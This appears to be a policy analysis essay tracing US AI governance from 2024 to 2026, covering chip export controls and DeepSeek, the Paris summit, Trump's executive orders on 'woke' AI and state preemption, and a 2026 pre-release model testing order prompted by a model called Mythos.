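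Dario Amodei came on the show on 28 February 2025, less than three weeks after the AI summit in Paris. The description of Hard Fork's *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025) lists the "arms race against China" among its subjects. According to a Japanese report by Benzinga, Amodei said he was more concerned about national security than about commercial competition from China. He said he had worried for about ten years that AI could strengthen autocracies, especially if most of the people who carry out a government's orders were replaced by machines that would never refuse. He was relieved by reports that the Trump administration planned to tighten chip export controls.

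The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that tighter controls would help Amodei's company. He also drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, that efficiency could still improve vastly and that the right software might one day need only dozens of chips. By the summer Nvidia was publicly attacking Amodei, accusing him in a statement to Fortune (2025) of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Anthropic stood by its support for "strong and balanced export controls".

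### The case that the controls backfired

Critics of the controls can point to the engineering in V3. American rules had left DeepSeek with chips with slow connections, so its engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which use less memory and are quicker to move. They also saved enough memory to avoid splitting the model in a way that needs constant communication between chips. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this work. DeepSeek then published what it had learned, so other Chinese companies could use it.

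The controls were meant to contain powerful AI, but they may also have helped spread it by encouraging the open-weight releases that alarmed safety experts. Chinese companies give away their models out of "strategic necessity", according to the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race, Key Policy Decisions* (December 2025). A company that can't get enough chips to serve users worldwide can still win users by letting them run the model on their own chips.

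Finally, a ban on the best American chips guarantees customers for Chinese ones. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would have found it much harder to sell against an unrestricted Nvidia. Sinica Podcast's *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs* linked China's advances in chipmaking to the collapse of Sullivan's doctrine. (EUV machines, which only ASML sells, print the finest features on advanced chips.)

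The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks. The investor Kevin Xu said in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* that the company had probably run its own data centre since 2019, before the controls existed, because its parent fund needed fast trading systems. He credited that experience for much of its skill with hardware. Efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips, and American companies could read DeepSeek's papers too. Xu expected DeepSeek to rush to buy Nvidia's products if Washington loosened the rules.

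The point about Chinese chipmakers is harder to answer. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and then joined Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that without controls the United States would be in a much tighter race. Schneider suggested that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, would have been ahead of Intel by then. They may be right about controls on chipmaking machines, which China has found very difficult to replace. But a ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers whether or not Huawei can get those machines, so the two policies need separate defences.

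### Trump lets Nvidia sell the H200

At first Trump did what Amodei had hoped. His administration effectively stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence. It reversed itself in July and the next month agreed to let Nvidia resume sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

On 8 December 2025 he went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the H100's processing speed with more and faster memory. It scores more than six times as high as the H20 and over three times the original limit, so Nvidia no longer had to weaken a chip before selling it to China. The government would take 25 percent of the revenue, as Sinocism noted. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, according to *AI Chips, Global Supply Chains and Tech Policy* (Reynolds and Modrich, 2025).

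WBUR's *Trump allows Nvidia to sell advanced AI computer chips to China* (2025) described the decision as a significant win for China. On the morning of the decision, a federal prosecutor in Texas announced the interception of $160 million worth of smuggled H100s and H200s. A few hours later, Trump offered to sell H200s to China legally. Schneider's fear of a trade had partly come true. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* called the policy "a disaster", and the episode raised the possibility that Trump would relax the rules on chipmaking equipment next.

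In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to allow such sales, which also opened the way for AMD's MI325X, Analytics India Magazine reported. Amodei understood the administration to be arguing that selling chips would tie China into American supply chains, but he was not persuaded. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), he compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

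The comparison overstates what one shipment of chips can do, but the administration's reasoning had a practical flaw. Beijing could limit how many American chips its companies bought, allowing them enough to stay competitive and steering the rest of their orders to Huawei. China would then get the computing power without becoming dependent on American suppliers.

### What 2026 added

In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which prompted talk of a second DeepSeek moment, according to CSIS's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"*. By then some of the most important chips for Chinese AI were outside China. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre and train its models there without importing the chips.

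Biden had tried to limit this in his last week in office, with a rule on how many advanced chips companies could send to most of the world. Trump's administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A later rule addresses the same problem. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, the Washington Sun reported.

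In January 2025, Newton and Schneider argued that Chinese companies needed more computing power than they could get at home. The new rule will hurt those companies only if that is still true. In December 2025, Schneider estimated that the West had 10 to 15 times as many advanced chips as China. He made the same case in 2026 in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*.

There is less evidence that the controls have kept Chinese models far behind. In January 2025, Newton estimated that DeepSeek had caught up with models that American companies had trained nine to twelve months earlier. A year and a half later, people were talking about a second DeepSeek moment. That talk doesn't measure the gap between American and Chinese models, and it leaves out models that American companies haven't released. But the United States probably hasn't built the widening lead that Sullivan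 wanted.

Defenders of the controls can fairly say that nobody has tried a strict version. Chinese companies could buy H800s, then H20s, then H200s, and for most of the period they could rent better chips abroad. The November rule is a more serious attempt, but its effect on models won't be visible for at least one release cycle. If Moonshot's next major model comes late and further behind, Amodei's argument will look much stronger.

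Roose's worry about open weights has held up better. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, on 4 November, two weeks before the new rule took effect. The rule may delay the company's next model, but anyone can download K3.1 Pro and run it on American chips.

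## The repeal of Biden's order, the Paris summit and Trump's own orders

Trump kept Biden's chip controls at first, but he revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. Roose and Newton had expected him to since the week of the election.

Hard Fork recorded *What Trump 2.0 Means for Tech + A.I. Made Me Basic* (2024) about a day after Trump's victory. Most of the segment was about Elon Musk, cryptocurrency and antitrust cases, and AI came up only for a couple of minutes near the end. Roose's first reaction was that the accelerationists had won. He named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as one of the people who wanted no rules in the way of the big AI companies. Roose took Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order as a sign that Trump would regulate AI much less than Kamala Harris would have.

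Newton agreed, but he thought Trump changed his mind too often for Silicon Valley to relax. He said Trump might decide that AI was "too woke" and turn against it, or that it was "too powerful" and stop companies from building it in a certain way. For about the first year, though, he expected "everyone" to be "moving very, very quickly".

He also wondered how long the investors around Trump would keep their influence, since so many earlier advisers had quit or fallen out with him. Roose expected committed partisans such as David Sacks to stay loyal. Sacks, another venture capitalist, became the White House's AI and crypto czar, and Trump followed his advice for most of the next year and a half, according to The Week's *AI*.

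### What the repeal ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, along with about 70 others. Agencies had already produced more than 60 of the reports, guidance documents and councils it called for, so the law firm Mintz thought the repeal was partly symbolic. Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* also pointed out that the Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a regulation requiring developers of advanced models to send the government safety information. After the repeal, the department no longer had an instruction to finalize it.

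Three days later, Trump signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It directed Sacks and other advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "dominance" in AI. They had 180 days to write an action plan. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies buy and use AI. The replacement memos, issued that April, still required agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" systems, although the government had stopped asking developers about their own precautions.

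The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department to test models, also survived. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained then that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Less than a year later, the administration needed the centre to test models, as it was originally meant to do.

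### Roose in Paris

The AI summits are international government meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed there that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say what level of risk would make them hold back a model. France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi a year later. Only the Bletchley meeting had "safety" in its title, while the Paris meeting was called the "AI Action Summit" and the New Delhi meeting the "AI Impact Summit".

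Roose described his trip to Paris in Hard Fork's *A.I. Accelerates in Paris + Can A.I. Fix Your Love Life?* (2025). According to the published description, he found people going full speed towards artificial general intelligence, with "a conspicuous lack of action on the safety front". According to a machine-made digest, he also contrasted Vice President JD Vance's speech with the concerns of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called the summit a missed opportunity in a statement that week. Amodei wanted governments to spend more time on keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of powerful models and the disruption of jobs.

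The French hosts had intended a change of tone. Emmanuel Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, promised a summit that would be "neither catastrophising, nor naive", Fortune (2025) reported. Vance went further, telling delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, thought the speech exposed a three-way rift between the United States, Europe and China over how to govern AI.

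Vance argued that restricting AI now would favour the companies already on top and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, in remarks quoted in *Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit* (Hendrix, 2025). As an example, he said the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, left small firms to choose between endless legal bills and the risk of huge fines, so some blocked European users. Olivia Zhu, who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, partly supported his point at a conference in Washington the same day. She had managed engineers at large technology companies when the GDPR came in, and some of them worked on compliance almost full-time.

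European leaders accepted some of this too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act as one set of rules in place of 27, but promised to cut red tape and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford thought Vance was right about a lot, but that much would depend on the details.

The point about compliance costs is good, and it explains why later American bills exempted small developers. The claim that incumbents want regulation to crush their competitors fits the evidence less well, because Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047 six months earlier.

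Neither argument explains why the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which had no legal force and would have cost a start-up nothing. The text endorsed international governance to keep AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", as The Cipher Brief quoted it. Hendrix counted more than 70 other signatories, including China, India and the EU. Britain also refused, but its reason was nearly the opposite of Vance's. According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, the British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, complained that the declaration ignored the risks that governments had acknowledged at Bletchley.

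Some people who supported safety rules hoped that the word "security" would win more support than "safety." Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on the day Roose's episode came out, and Frazier, Givens and colleagues (2025), in *Lawfare Daily*, discussed whether the Paris summit marked a formal change from safety to security. After Vance's speech, Newton wrote in Platformer that an AI policy of "let's see what happens" was dangerously negligent.

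Hard Fork seems to have paid much less attention to the other summits. Its episode descriptions from the weeks of the Bletchley and New Delhi summits don't list either as a subject. The hosts led with Newton's visit to the White House in November 2023 and with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026.

### The Action Plan and "woke" AI

Companies and advocacy groups sent the White House suggestions for the action plan, and the hosts went through them in the Hard Fork episode *A.I. Action Plans + The College Student Who Broke Job Interviews*. Trump released the plan on 23 July 2025 at an event called "Winning the AI Race", where he also signed three executive orders. One sped up permits for data centres, another promoted exports of American AI systems, and the third was about political bias in the models that federal agencies buy.

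Goldman (2025) concluded in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that the agenda left ethics and safety behind. That was true of the speeches and of most of the plan's 90 or so recommendations, which were about removing rules and building infrastructure. But the plan also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for research into how models work and how to control them. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan as a White House adviser, came on the show that November to explain how the policies were developed.

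Roose and Newton discussed the plan and the orders two days after the signing, in Hard Fork's *Trump Fights 'Woke' A.I. + We Hear Out Our Critics* (2025). According to its description, the episode explains how the government meant to go after "political bias" in chatbots and whether anyone would resist.

Under the order, agencies may buy a language model only if it follows two principles. The model should answer factual questions accurately, and, under the second principle, neutrality, its developer should not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Agencies must write both principles into their contracts. A company that breaks them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. A company can meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, such as showing the agency the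 model's standing instructions.

In the administration's defence, the government, like any customer, can decide what to buy. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models behave in the open market, but has a duty not to spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The complaint had a factual basis, since Google had withdrawn that feature in 2024 and apologised. Supporters saw the order as an overdue check on the industry, while critics compared it to the ideological tests that China sets for its chatbots, according to Lawfare.

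A speaker on the Hard Fork episode, unnamed in the published listing, called the effort "just plainly unconstitutional" under the First Amendment. The objection is that the government can choose its suppliers but cannot use its money to control what they tell everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required private health groups to adopt the government's opposition to prostitution to get funding. AI companies usually sell the same underlying model to the government and the public, so a contract term could change what ordinary users read. The order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, which makes it hard to present as neutral between points of view.

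The strength of this objection depends on how agencies apply the order. If a company can comply by giving different instructions to the version of its model that it sells to the government, the order looks like an ordinary purchasing rule. If officials hint that contracts depend on how the public version talks about Trump, the order looks like censorship, and a company with a large contract may give in without going to court.

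### The hosts hear from their critics

The second half of the same episode featured critics of Hard Fork's AI coverage. The hosts asked them to address complaints that the show hyped AI too much and played down the harm it could do. The critics were the technology and labour writer Brian Merchant, the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik, the Times columnist Ross Douthat, the newsletter writer Max Read, and Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and researchers.

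The two complaints can go together, because a show that expects machines to surpass people may focus on future catastrophes and neglect workers who are losing income now. Earlier that year, Gopnik and three colleagues had argued in the journal *Science* that large models are best understood as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, and not as developing minds. People who accept this view will still want rules for AI, but probably rules about work, information and who controls the systems. They will see less importance in laws like SB 1047 and SB 53, which were written around catastrophic risks from the largest models.

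### The order against state laws

Trump's plan to lighten regulation did little about regulation by the states. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Some in their party grew uneasy about it, as Newton described that June in Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By November the White House had drafted an executive order instead, which CSIS's *Trump's Draft AI Preemption Order, EU AI Act Delays* discussed.

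Trump signed it on 11 December 2025 as Executive Order 14365. It aims at preemption, meaning federal action that overrides or blocks state law on the same subject. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) explained that only Congress can override state laws directly. The order instead set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a national law for Congress.

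Gentry Locke's *Executive Order Targeting State AI Regulation Shakes Up State Enforcement* gives the official case for the order, which was that companies could not cope with a "patchwork" of state rules. Republicans were not alone in this worry. Zhu had said in February that having to understand even ten different state frameworks would be a huge burden on companies, and that government, especially at the state level, could use more technical talent in AI. But she wanted federal leadership, and the order tried to remove state rules before there was anything to replace them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025) made this its main objection, and also reported that Newsom had called the policy a "con".

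The legal basis was weak as well. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham, predicted that the order would fail as soon as it was challenged in court, and defended this view in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025). A lawsuit has to show that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. The threat to withhold money might still deter a poor state with an unfinished bill, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later. In the spring of 2026, Trump officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their bills, which suggests that the order had not been enough to deter them.

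Hard Fork's episode came out the day after the signing and led with Australia's social media ban. The episode's reading list includes the order, next to the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. In the last segment, the hosts gave updates on three of the year's biggest stories, probably including the order and the chip decision.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The show gave far more time to the administration's fight with Anthropic, discussing it in four episodes in just over two weeks, including an emergency episode. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's order. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems, and the Defense Department called the company a "supply chain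 risk". This was a much harsher use of the government's buying power than anything in the "woke" AI order.

Anthropic then built Mythos, a model that the government badly wanted. The model, which the hosts covered on 10 April, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to a small number of companies. The White House opposed a plan to increase that number from about 50 to 120. By early May, officials were considering a formal review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI early access to theirs. In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Newton noted that Trump was reviving a Biden-era idea that his own officials had mocked. On 15 May, in an episode titled "A.I. Safety Is So Back", Newton and Roose discussed why the administration was changing its position.

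Trump signed the order on 2 June, after a delay, according to CSIS's *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay*. It invites companies to give the government access to new models before releasing them, whereas Biden's order required companies to hand over the results of their own tests. Government testers can learn more by examining a model themselves, so the new arrangement could be better when companies cooperate. It is weaker when they refuse, and a company with something worrying to hide has the most reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to give the old AI Safety Institute similar access.

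Newton's guess of November 2024 was about half right. Companies moved very quickly in Trump's first year, and the White House then became alarmed at how powerful a model was. The complaint about "woke" AI came six months into the term, sooner than Newton's timetable implied, but Trump never turned against the technology as a whole. Nor did Trump stop anyone from building a model, the stronger possibility Newton had raised. The White House came closest to that when it opposed wider access to Mythos. Wildeford had made a similar forecast after the Paris summit, when many people thought concern about safety was finished. He correctly expected opinion to look quite different again in 2026.

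By May, Sacks had left his post as czar to join a presidential advisory council. Newton expected the accelerationists' decline to bring tighter chip controls, and wrote that he would "settle for" an administration that was late to take the dangers seriously. He shared some of the critics' fear that officials would use safety reviews to punish models they considered woke or to extract favours from companies. The June order reduces that danger because it creates no licence that officials could withhold, although the Pentagon punished Anthropic without a licensing law.
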